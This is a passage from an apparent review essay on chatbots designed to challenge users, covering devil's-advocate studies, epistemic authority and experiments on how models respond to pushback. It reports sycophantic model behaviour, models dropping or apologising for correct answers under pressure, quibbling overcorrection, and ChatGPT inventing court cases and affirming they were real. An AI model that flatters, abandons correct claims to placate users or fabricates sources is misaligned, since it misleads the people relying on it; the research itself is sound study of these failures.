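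Sarkar's provocateur asks where the user's arguments are thin, what she has assumed and whether the task is worth doing at all, instead of writing her report or email for her. These are mostly questions and criticisms, with some counterargument. Sarkar calls them "fallible provocations", meaning they can be wrong and still be useful if they make the user think. That seems reasonable for a professor who can dismiss a bad objection, but it is riskier for an untrained reader, who needs the help more and is less able to tell which objections are bad.

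Sarkar also expects constant criticism to frustrate people, and takes this as a reason to look beyond chat. For example, a word processor could map the claims and evidence in a draft, and a spreadsheet could prompt users to write down the assumptions behind a formula. He leaves open what kind of provocations to show, how many and how often.

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, went much further. They invert behaviours of current chatbots, so their category includes systems that are rude, dismissive, interrupting or hostile. They distinguish three types of antagonism: in the adversarial type, the system plays against the user as in a game that only one can win; in the argumentative type, it opposes her beliefs, values or ideas; and in the personal type, it attacks her behaviour, appearance or character. The argumentative type is the closest to a challenge as defined here.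 Some of the benefits they hope for, such as catharsis and resilience to insults, have little to do with knowing more.

Their evidence is exploratory. They prompted language models to be antagonistic and tried the results on themselves. One of them found that brainstorming went better with Debbie Downer, a system that harshly criticises any idea, and kept using it. Llama 2 told another that quitting smoking was a stupid idea. They also ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic systems, including one that would step in when a user was about to overspend on food delivery. The workshop shows that people can imagine uses for antagonism, but nobody measured whether the inventions would work.

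The smoking reply shows a weakness in inversion. A chatbot that reverses automatic agreement will attack a good plan as readily as a bad one, so it does not satisfy the second premise, that it can challenge users on the merits. Cai and colleagues recognise that such systems can do harm, and they require the user's consent.

Later proposals use challenge more selectively or for a different purpose. *Skeptical Chatbot*, by De Silva, Halloluwa and colleagues (2026), describes a version of GPT-4 adapted for auditors, whose profession requires them to doubt what clients tell them. When a finance chief explains a jump in revenue without producing any documents, the chatbot suggests that the auditor ask for them and check when the goods were delivered. It mainly questions the client's claims, so the auditor can welcome the challenge without having been wrong about anything. De Silva and colleagues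 report that it beat ordinary GPT-4 on their own benchmark, which assessed the chatbot's replies. This result doesn't show whether auditors make better judgements when they use it.

*Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)* (2025) proposes a system that presents coherent but contradictory perspectives and delays resolving them, so that users have to work out a synthesis themselves. This might suit the question about Jefferson, but if a user asked whether five years of gains guarantee a sixth, the system would withhold a useful answer.

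### Sincere and assigned dissent

Groups appointed devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the favoured view, long before chatbots were given the role. Some research on group decisions supports the practice. But in 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues reported that assigned devil's advocates stimulate less thought than people who sincerely disagree. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, draw the lesson that dissent is most powerful when the dissenters believe what they say, and that this effect is hard to reproduce through role-play.

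There are at least two possible reasons, and they have different consequences for chatbots. The first is that people argue badly for things they don't believe. A language model may not have this problem, because it can write a fluent case for almost any position. Chiang and colleagues hoped for this, and also pointed out that a chatbot spares people the social risk of being the one who always objects. They said that an instructed model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints". That seems wrong given the 2001 finding, since the human advocates' dissent was inauthentic because they had been told which view to argue.

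The second possible reason is that listeners discount an advocate who they know is only playing a part, and fluency wouldn't solve that. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) argues that language models make poor challengers in a live debate because they have no beliefs, goals or social stakes, so their opposition can feel artificial. The paper proposes using the chatbot for rehearsal instead. A person first forms an idea alone, then has the chatbot help her express it, and finally asks it for the objections that other people are likely to raise, before she debates the idea with them.

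A chatbot instructed to oppose whatever the user says resembles the assigned advocate. One that objects only when its assessment goes against the user's claim resembles the sincere dissenter in one important way, even if it has no beliefs. The user can learn something from its objection, because it would not have objected if it had assessed the claim as true.

By the earlier calculation, the verdict of a chatbot that always disagrees should leave the woman's confidence where it was. Its arguments are another matter. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that a company made a profit last year, and asks a chatbot to argue that it did not. Suppose also that the chatbot finds a strong objection 60 per cent of the time when such a belief is false, but only 20 per cent of the time when it is true. If she receives a strong objection, then

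$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{strong objection}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57$$

If the objection is weak, the same calculation gives 89 per cent. The chatbot disagreed with her in both cases, but finding only a weak objection after a hard search for a good one is a reason for her to be more confident.

This works only if she can tell strong objections from weak ones. If the chatbot writes so well that its objections sound strong nine times in ten, whether or not she is right, a strong-sounding objection should leave her confidence at 80 per cent. If she takes the objection at face value, her confidence will drop to 57 per cent instead. The danger is realistic, since de Jong and colleagues cite research in which incorrect AI explanations often convinced people more than correct ones.

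### Devil's advocates in groups

Chiang and colleagues tested a devil's advocate that used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. Groups of people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then made a final prediction, with the majority view becoming the group's decision. The researchers had removed Black defendants with few earlier offences from RiskComp's training data, so it was right about only 48 per cent of such defendants, compared with 66 per cent overall.

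The devil's advocate argued either against RiskComp or against the majority of the group. In some groups it only asked questions at the start, while in others it replied throughout the discussion. Groups relied on RiskComp more appropriately when the advocate argued against it throughout the discussion, presumably because of the arguments or the discussion they started, since the advocate's verdict was fixed in advance. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on how appropriately groups relied on RiskComp.

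However, the improvement came mainly on ordinary cases, not on the defendants for whom RiskComp was least reliable. This gives little support to the hope that a devil's advocate will protect people in the cases a machine handles badly. People in these groups made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

In a newer experiment that timed its opposition differently, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members saw four of them, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The members' information pointed them to different candidates, so they could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew.

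In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives. Although it could not assess whether the group was wrong, it challenged the group only when there were signs of haste, which a chatbot can detect without knowing the answer.

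All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of the assisted groups, compared with 32.6 per cent of the others. Where the chatbot addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 attributes compared with 1.7. But nearly everyone received a summary and most encountered the chatbot as devil's advocate, so we cannot tell how much the devil's advocate role contributed. The assisted groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Because a group succeeded only if all three members chose correctly, some of the gain may have come from persuading a last dissenter.

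The people in those groups were equals. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups with unequal power. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors' evaluation would affect her pay. Each group made one decision without a chatbot and one with it.

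In half the groups, the chatbot produced its own counterarguments after every eight turns. In the other half, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, because nobody could trace an objection back to them.

The private channel instead made juniors feel less free to disagree. On a seven-point scale, they rated this psychological safety at 4.25 without the chatbot, 4.08 with its counterarguments alone and 3.17 with the private channel. Their satisfaction with the process was 3.79 without the chatbot, 4.92 with the counterarguments alone and 2.92 with the private channel. Juniors with the channel typed more characters but not more messages, and the difference in characters was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

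The interviews suggest that the seniors gave the junior's sincere objections little weight because they took them for a machine's. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The channel protected the junior from retaliation, but it also prevented the seniors from recognising that the reasons were hers. This fits the idea that listeners respond to dissent according to how sincere they think it is. The evidence is only suggestive, because the chatbot also reworded and delayed the messages, and only 12 juniors used the channel.

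The chatbot's own counterarguments may have helped juniors by making them feel less alone. One junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out, and a junior quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said much the same. The groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether listening to the junior would have led to better decisions.

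### Constructive conflict in design

Design problems often have no correct answer either, and an objection can help by reminding the designer of someone they forgot. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. The students drafted their ideas, spent about 15 minutes on one of three activities, and then revised their drafts.

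One group reviewed its own work. Another followed written steps for thinking through conflicts between the people the design would affect. The third received two rounds of four objections from an agent running on GPT-4.1, each made on behalf of an affected group. The agent's instructions were to be adversarial and confrontational and not to suggest fixes.

| Average per student | Own review | Written steps | Agent |
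|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students challenged by the agent or by written steps edited more ideas, and reported reconsidering more, than those who reviewed their own work. The two challenged groups did not differ significantly on edits, so much of the benefit may have come from thinking about conflict, which written steps can also prompt. Only the agent's group scored significantly higher than the self-review group on changed thinking, but that alone doesn't show that the agent did better than the written steps.

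The students judged the agent's objections for themselves, labelling about half useful and a quarter not useful. They marked the rest as unclear or gave them labels of their own. One student proposed a chatbot that would resolve any question online. The agent objected that older people might not use smartphones or computers, and the student changed the design so that the chatbot passed people on to the city's call centre. The student could judge that objection on its content, even though the agent would have objected to any design.

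Students could also mark ideas they did not want the agent to attack again, and 11 of the 15 did so. Some protected their plans to use AI, on the grounds that the benefits outweighed the risks. This left the decision with the students, but it also let them shield ideas that may have deserved further objections.

One student ignored the aggressive tone and focused on the information, while another felt discouraged by criticism of every part of the design. Because the agent had only one tone, we can't tell from the experiment whether a politer version would have worked as well. Independent judges did not rate the finished designs, so it is also unclear whether the extra edits improved them. Han and Martelaro add that invented objections cannot show how common or serious a concern is among real residents.

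## Whether a chatbot is entitled to disagree

The design students could judge the agent's objections because they knew their own designs, but a user who asks about an unfamiliar subject often can't. If a chatbot tells the woman with the savings that five years of gains do not predict a sixth, she may be unable to check this and have to decide how much to trust the chatbot.

The second premise is that a chatbot can object when a claim or an inference is faulty and hold back when it is sound. Philosophers have worked on part of this by asking when a source knows enough for its disagreement to count. The premise also depends on how the chatbot behaves. If it drops an objection as soon as the user complains, she learns very little from it, however well informed the chatbot is.

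### What makes a source an authority

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed on a subject that others may rely on its word. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a more exact definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for a person, in a particular domain and at a particular time, if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach some goal, such as having true beliefs. The source must be able to help because it is in a substantially better position than she is.

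Authority in this sense is relative. A dermatologist is an authority on rashes for most patients but not for another dermatologist. Thinking that a source is an authority does not make it one. A chatbot might also draw on excellent information but tell a user whatever she wants to hear. Its information would then not help her, and the chatbot would seem to fail Jäger's definition, which requires an authority to be "prepared" to help.

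Some philosophers would rule out software because they think an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange prefers accounts that require only that an authority be in a better epistemic position, partly because it seems obvious to him that some AI systems already serve as authorities. This is not a strong argument, since people can treat a source as an authority by mistake. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a different critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, arguing that the comparison with experts was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. That weaker claim is enough for the woman deciding whether to change her mind about the shares, because the chatbot's reliability matters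 more to her decision than whether it believes anything.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

If a chatbot did qualify as an authority and told the woman she was wrong, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski would say she should simply adopt its belief. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) explains this view before criticising it. Zagzebski holds that an authority's word gives a person a preemptive reason, which replaces her other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. She still has those other reasons, but they no longer count. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority does not weigh it against being late or the price of a ticket.

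The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose the woman would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions about companies right on her own, the authority would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 66 questions and disagree on 34, of which the authority gets 27 right and she gets 7 right. If she always adopts its answer, she gets 90 right. If she defers in only half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80 right, and any such compromise gives her fewer correct answers than always deferring.

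Zagzebski also compares people with rats at predicting a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to bet on green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

People can also go wrong when they weigh an authority's word, because they use the same faulty judgement that made them need an authority. Lackey's example is a man who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs the colleague's opinion against his own impressions, his prejudices will affect the weighing. Similarly, the woman with the savings might dismiss a warning about the company because it has had five good years.

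But Raz's argument assumes that she has no other relevant information. Suppose she can sometimes tell that the authority has overlooked something, and keeps her own answer in 10 of the 34 disagreements. If she is right in 6 of those 10, she gets 92 questions right, more than if she always deferred. Keeping her own answer therefore helps only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is right more often than not. The third user in the earlier example had this ability to tell good advice from bad, while the first had not shown it.

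Lackey has two objections to Zagzebski's view of authority that don't depend on numbers. Zagzebski allows a person to accept an authority if she conscientiously judges that its beliefs will survive her own reflection better than those she would form alone. But someone raised among white supremacists could make that judgement about her community, because the community shaped the beliefs she reflects with. And if a pastor whom Lackey regarded as a moral authority told her that women are morally inferior to men, on this view she would have to set aside all her evidence to the contrary, and would have nothing left with which to reject the claim. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers instead.

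Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI. A system with an impressive record may look infallible and lead users to assume it has already considered whatever they know. It also shows fewer signs of failure than a person who hesitates or contradicts herself, and it may give no reasons to replace the ones the user has set aside. The last point applies better to a program that labels medical scans than to a chatbot. A chatbot will give reasons for almost anything, but it is hard to know whether they are good.

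His alternative is a total evidence view, in which an AI system's output is one reason among others. He spells it out as a rule. The user should defer to an AI authority unless

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors,
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

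This is closer to preemption than its name suggests, since a user who meets none of these exceptions defers. But the exceptions cover many cases. Lange concludes that few current AI systems would qualify as authorities, and that the nearest examples are narrow, such as medical imaging systems tested in rigorous clinical trials. A general chatbot has no validated domain in most conversations. The last exception would also apply to the woman if she had a secure pension and hadn't mentioned it.

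Preemption fits badly with the case for a chatbot that challenges users. If the chatbot's word should replace a user's own reasons, she has nothing to reconsider, and the best reply would be a verdict with no explanation. On the total evidence view, she weighs the chatbot's word together with her own reasons. This view also suggests that a chatbot needs much less standing to raise an objection than to have its word accepted. When a child says a sum is wrong, an adult can check it without asking whether the child is an authority on arithmetic.

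### How a user could tell

A user who can't check a chatbot's objection has to judge the source. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) describes five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them to some extent.

One way to decide whether a chatbot is entitled to disagree is to ask whether it is an authoritative source. Magnus thinks it cannot be, because it has a model of how people talk about the world but no separate model of the world, and it produces sentences regardless of whether they are true. He considers a counterexample, a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which researchers found to have an internal representation of the board. But ordinary chatbots learn from everything people write about Othello, including Shakespeare's play, so he expects the other material to sometimes cause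 errors.

People also judge writers by their style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to pick up a subject's language while learning its content. Chatbots can write like physicists whether or not the physics is right, so their style is not a reliable sign of knowledge.

Readers can still reject a chatbot's absurd claims by asking whether they are plausible, but this test works less well for deciding which claims to accept. This is because a person usually signals whether she is asserting something or guessing, and Magnus argues that a chatbot's expressions of confidence or doubt are not connected to any such difference.

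Another method is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where ours does. Magnus tried it with ChatGPT on a thesis in the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers mention by name. ChatGPT explained the well-known argument behind the thesis quite well. When Magnus then asked about the thesis itself, which ChatGPT had earlier said it knew nothing about, it wrote several confident paragraphs that were often badly wrong.

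The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots helps little, and he wonders why we need the chatbot if we also consult ordinary sources. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were.

Magnus based his examples on the ChatGPT of 2023, and some are out of date. Many chatbots now search the web and link to pages, so a user can check a citation in seconds. His claim that it makes no sense to state a chatbot's reliability as a percentage also looks too strong, because researchers can state it for a particular model and set of questions. Alnasser and colleagues, whose experiment is discussed below, put 70 factual questions to 14 models without web search and estimated that about 96 per cent of the answers were correct. But some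 of the questions asked for well-known facts, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. Magnus's point about testing still holds, because a perfect score on such questions is little evidence that a chatbot will be right about an obscure thesis or one company's debts.

He admits that his survey does not prove that chatbots are untrustworthy. The survey also concerns only whether to believe chatbots, so his doubts apply most to corrections and much less to questions, or to criticism that users can follow themselves.

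### Disagreement between equals

If a chatbot is seldom an authority, perhaps its disagreement counts as much as that of an equally well-informed friend, whom philosophers call an epistemic peer. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) takes from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

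He is defending the equal weight view, on which people must give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own and may not dismiss her merely because she disagrees. To dismiss her, they need an independent reason, such as "she has had four glasses of wine". "She got $45, so she must have made a mistake" doesn't qualify, because it assumes the point in dispute. On the opposing steadfast view, someone can rationally keep her belief, for example because she has evidence or an insight that she cannot fully communicate. Defenders of equal weight reply that the peer may have such evidence too.

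It is hard to say what would make a chatbot a peer. Philosophers often compare people by their intelligence, evidence and freedom from bias, but Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that we can apply such terms to AI without misdescribing it. A thinner notion of a peer, as someone equally likely to be right, requires no beliefs or intelligence. Defenders of equal weight themselves argue from the case of two equally reliable thermometers that show different temperatures, where it would be silly to favour one because it is mine.

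In this thinner sense, equal weight follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the woman's chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and *q* the chatbot's, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree,

$$P(\text{she is right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

If she and the chatbot are each right 80 per cent of the time, this comes to 50 per cent, and she should suspend judgement. If the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, she should still be 63 per cent sure, as calculated earlier, and if it is right 90 per cent of the time, she should be only 31 per cent sure. A chatbot's objections are right more often than not only if it is more reliable than the user on that kind of question (*q* > *p*).

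She will rarely know *q*, especially if it varies with topic and wording as much as Magnus thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in real disagreements usually have little idea who is better placed to judge, and it is plausible that they should then respond as they would to a peer. The formula gives this some support, because only the chatbot's average reliability matters for a single disagreement. If she thinks it equally likely that the chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time and that it is always right, she should treat it as right 80 per cent of the time. But this doesn't help if she has no idea what the average is.

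An apparent disagreement between peers may also arise because each side has different evidence. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system that performs comparably to clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. The system draws on the outcomes of similar patients, while the doctor has talked to the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding after earlier bad experiences.

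Others have proposed that the doctor should defer to the system, overrule it, or ask a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues think each may be right in some cases, but object to making any one of them a general policy before asking what the disagreement is about. The doctor and the system might both be wrong, or each partly right. The same applies to the woman with a secure pension that the chatbot doesn't know about. Averaging her confidence with the chatbot's would be a poor substitute for telling it about the pension and seeing whether its objection still holds.

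### What models do when users object

If she does tell it, we want the chatbot to change its advice because the pension matters, not because she sounded annoyed. Alnasser and colleagues (September 2026) ran the largest of the relevant comparisons. They studied users who challenge a model rather than chatbots that challenge users, but the results matter for both. People often argue back when a chatbot objects, and an objection is of little use if the chatbot drops it under any pressure.

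The researchers wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each of 14 models answered, received a scripted challenge and replied. Some challenges disputed the claim, its grounds, the model's competence or its right to advise. Others appealed to established knowledge or warned that the advice might do harm. Each type of challenge came in three strengths. For example, a mild challenge to a fact questioned whether it was quite right, while a strong one called it completely false. The researchers paired each question only with the types of challenge that suited it, which produced 2,310 scenarios, nearly half of them about advice, and 32,340 replies across the 14 models.

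A language model then labelled each reply in four layers.

| Layer | Possible labels | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | Maintained, modified, abandoned, replaced | Maintained 65.0%, modified 18.4%, abandoned 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Where authority lay afterwards | With the model, with an outside expert or source, with the user | With the model 75.0% |
| How the model handled the user | Validated, neutral, resisted | Validated 85.1%, resisted 2.3% |
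| What support it offered | Bare assertion, reasoning, appeal to unnamed authority, named evidence | Reasoning 55.9%, named evidence 12.0% |

The typical reply was polite and kept the original claim. About a third of replies contained an apology, and 59 per cent of these kept the claim, compared with 68 per cent of those without one. In one case a model had correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989. When challenged, it told the user she was right, apologised for its error and gave 1989 again. The share of replies containing an apology rose from 22.5 per cent after mild challenges to 42.4 per cent after strong ones. A user who takes an apology as a sign that the chatbot has found a mistake will often be wrong, which supports Magnus's warning about expressions of doubt.

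How often models kept their advice depended on how users challenged it. When users attacked the grounds for the advice, models kept it 9.4 percentage points more often than they did on average for advice. When users denied the model's right to advise, models kept it 6.7 points less often than average, even though "you are not qualified" contains no information about whether the advice is good. This drop was 26.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, while a few models hardly reacted.

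Models also passed authority to someone else in 28 per cent of replies about advice, rising to 57 per cent for health and 49 per cent for law. They did so much less often in politics and religion, where there is no obvious professional to consult. The labels don't distinguish responsible referrals from evasive ones. When challenged on advice about frequent migraines, one model apologised and said it wasn't authorised to give medical advice. Another said that migraines three or four times a week are a warning sign that needs a professional evaluation. Both replies count as abandoning the claim and transferring authority, but only the second explains why the user should see a professional.

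GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small model, did so in about 40 per cent. Neither size nor developer fully explains the differences between models. The small Qwen model abandoned its claims in only about 1.8 per cent of replies. Two Anthropic models also behaved differently. When users disputed a fact, Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 points more often than it usually did, while Haiku 4.5 was among the models that maintained their claims least and yielded most to users.

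We can put more weight on the finding that models dropped about 17 per cent of their claims than on the exact share they maintained unchanged. When two people labelled the same 100 replies, they agreed on what had happened to the claim in 69 per cent of cases, a kappa of 0.54 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They had most trouble deciding how far a model had revised its claim. Kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers asked only whether the model had kept the claim, in full or in modified form, or dropped it.

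The challenges were also artificial. The researchers sent them regardless of what the model had said, and none contained a counterargument or a new fact. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to pressure but provides little evidence of how they respond to good reasons.

### When holding firm is a virtue

About 96 per cent of the factual answers were right to begin with, so a model that never changed its answers when challenged would have done very well on those questions. A second model might correct three-quarters of its errors when challenged but also give up 5 per cent of its right answers. If 96 of 100 original answers are right, the first model ends with 96 right and the second with about 94. If only 60 are right, the first ends with 60 and the second with 87. A test made of easy questions will therefore favour the model that never changes its answers, and developers who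 trained against such a test could end up with chatbots that nobody can correct.

Alnasser and colleagues summarise several earlier studies that put more sustained pressure on models. Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46 per cent of the time when users simply asked whether they were sure, and that accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. Other studies found that models changed their positions and became less accurate over several rounds of pressure. Kumaran and colleagues reported in 2025 that models are overconfident in their first answer but overreact to criticism, which could make the same model resist correction in one exchange and give in in the next.

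The low rate for GPT-5.2 suggests that newer models drop their claims less readily when challenged. Comparing the 46 per cent with the 17 per cent of claims dropped in 2026 is unreliable evidence for this, because the questions, challenges and measures were different and the 2026 experiment included several old small models. That experiment also stopped after a single challenge, whereas a confident user may object four or five times. Developers replace their models every few months, so any figure for a particular model soon goes out of date.

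Developers have written down how they want their models to disagree. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest. Claude should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone, and should disagree even with experts when it has good reason. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic or change the factual content of an answer because of how the user phrases the question. The models may push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision.

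Both companies' stated policies call for a chatbot that improves the user's epistemic position while still recognising her as a knower. But a rule to disagree when there is good reason does not help a model recognise a good reason, and models trained by the same company can behave as differently as Sonnet and Haiku did.

### Disputing what is true

A chatbot trained or told to disagree more could also start objecting to correct claims. There is much less research on this than on sycophancy. Researchers could count such objections with the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built. Alnasser and colleagues' experiment can't show how common they are, because the scripted users who disputed facts were nearly always wrong. The models openly resisted the user in only 2.3 per cent of replies, but a model can dispute a true claim without sounding hostile.

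A few of their examples do show that asking a model for a fault can lead it to produce one. When told that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, 9 November 1989, was factually incorrect, one model replied that the wall did not exactly fall, but was opened on that date and largely dismantled later. Another had said that a third of the US Senate comes up for election every two years, and after a vague complaint it specified 33 or 34 per cent, depending on the group of senators. Neither reply is false, but the original answers needed no correction. A chatbot instructed to challenge users could quibble in the same way about something they had got right.

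To measure overcorrection, researchers would have to present a chatbot with both true and false claims from users and count its objections to each. Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 80 are true. An agreeable chatbot objects to 8 of the 20 false claims and 2 of the 80 true ones, so 80 per cent of its objections are justified. Its developers then train it to disagree more, and it objects to 16 of the false claims and 24 of the true ones. It now leaves 4 false claims unchallenged instead of 12, but only 40 per cent of its objections are justified. On a test that counted only unwarranted agreement, this would look like a large improvement.

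## Whether users reconsider when a chatbot disagrees

The third premise is that users reconsider when a chatbot disagrees with them. Even a chatbot that objected only when it had good grounds would make no difference if users ignored it. To test the premise, researchers have to compare what people think before and after the chatbot replies.

### What counts as reconsidering

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, distinguish a belief switch, in which a person changes sides, from a belief shift, in which her conviction becomes stronger or weaker. Their experiment with 304 people measured both while varying how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Suppose the woman with the savings is 80 per cent sure that her shares will keep rising. If a correction brings her down to 60 per cent, she has shifted without switching, and a study that counted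 only switches would record no effect. If it brings her down to 40 per cent, she has switched. The correction might instead make her more confident, raising her to 90 per cent. An average across users can hide such a rise, because another person's fall can cancel it out.

Studies of political opinion often measure extremity, usually as the distance between a person's answer and the middle of the scale. Someone who goes from strongly supporting gun control to strongly opposing it has changed her mind completely, but her extremity is the same as before. Extremity also differs from certainty, since people can be quite sure of a moderate opinion.

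None of these measures shows how much a user thought. The woman might drop to 60 per cent merely because the chatbot sounded sure of itself, or she might think about the objection for an hour and stay at 80 per cent with better reasons. Asking her whether she learned anything would not be enough, because she could feel that she had without having done so. She could be impressed by the point about companies that collapsed after five good years, for example, but fail to apply it to a friend's tip a week later.

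### Harm from flattery or benefit from challenge

Many experiments compare a chatbot that agrees with users to one that criticises them. If users of the agreeing chatbot end up more certain, either agreement raised their certainty or criticism lowered the other group's. The invented figures below show average certainty, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three possible scenarios.

| | After an agreeing chatbot | After a neutral chatbot | After a critical chatbot |
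|---|---|---|---|
| Only agreement has an effect | 78 | 70 | 70 |
| Only criticism has an effect | 70 | 70 | 62 |
| Both have an effect | 74 | 70 | 66 |

The gap between the agreeing and the critical chatbot is 8 points in every row. The first row describes a world where the third premise is false and replacing flattery with neutral replies would do as much good as replacing it with criticism. Only the middle column, which shows the neutral chatbot, distinguishes the three rows. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts had no neutral chatbot, because their comparison chatbot often told people they were in the wrong.

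Ibrahim and colleagues designed their research around this problem. Their neutral chatbot presents several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and two of their five studies add a challenging chatbot that questions the user's views and offers counterarguments. They checked that each chatbot behaved as intended by measuring sycophantic behaviour in its replies and asking participants how it had come across. The sycophantic group ended up significantly more certain than the challenging group, but not significantly more certain than the neutral group. This could mean that the difference came mostly from the challenge. The neutral group may also have fallen somewhere in between, with the study able to detect only the larger gap.

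Researchers also have to decide what counts as neutral, because an ordinary chatbot without special instructions may already be agreeable. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers sent such a chatbot 60 opening messages about 30 decisions. It agreed with the user in 26 of the tasks, disagreed in one, flattered her in 29 and criticised her in none. If a challenging chatbot did better than this one, its whole advantage might come from the absence of flattery.

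That study also has a control group and measures decisions as well as opinions. It tests whether talking to the chatbot moves two groups' final decisions further apart or closer together. If the groups start out leaning in opposite directions, a chatbot that agrees with everybody should widen the gap, while challenges that people take seriously should narrow it.

Another option is to have the control group talk to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. This accounts for changes that would happen anyway. For example, people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a slightly milder one the second time, because the first was partly due to chance. But an unrelated conversation contains no arguments about the issue, so a difference between the groups might show only that people respond to hearing the other side. A balanced chatbot also presents the other side, so comparing against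 one is a stricter test of whether chatbots should push back.

### Arguing about gun control

The largest experiments on disagreement concern American politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, reports three of them, with 3,285 people in total. The details of the groups come from a news report, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

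In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default chatbot, a second with a version told to validate their views, and a third with one told to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and discussing abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

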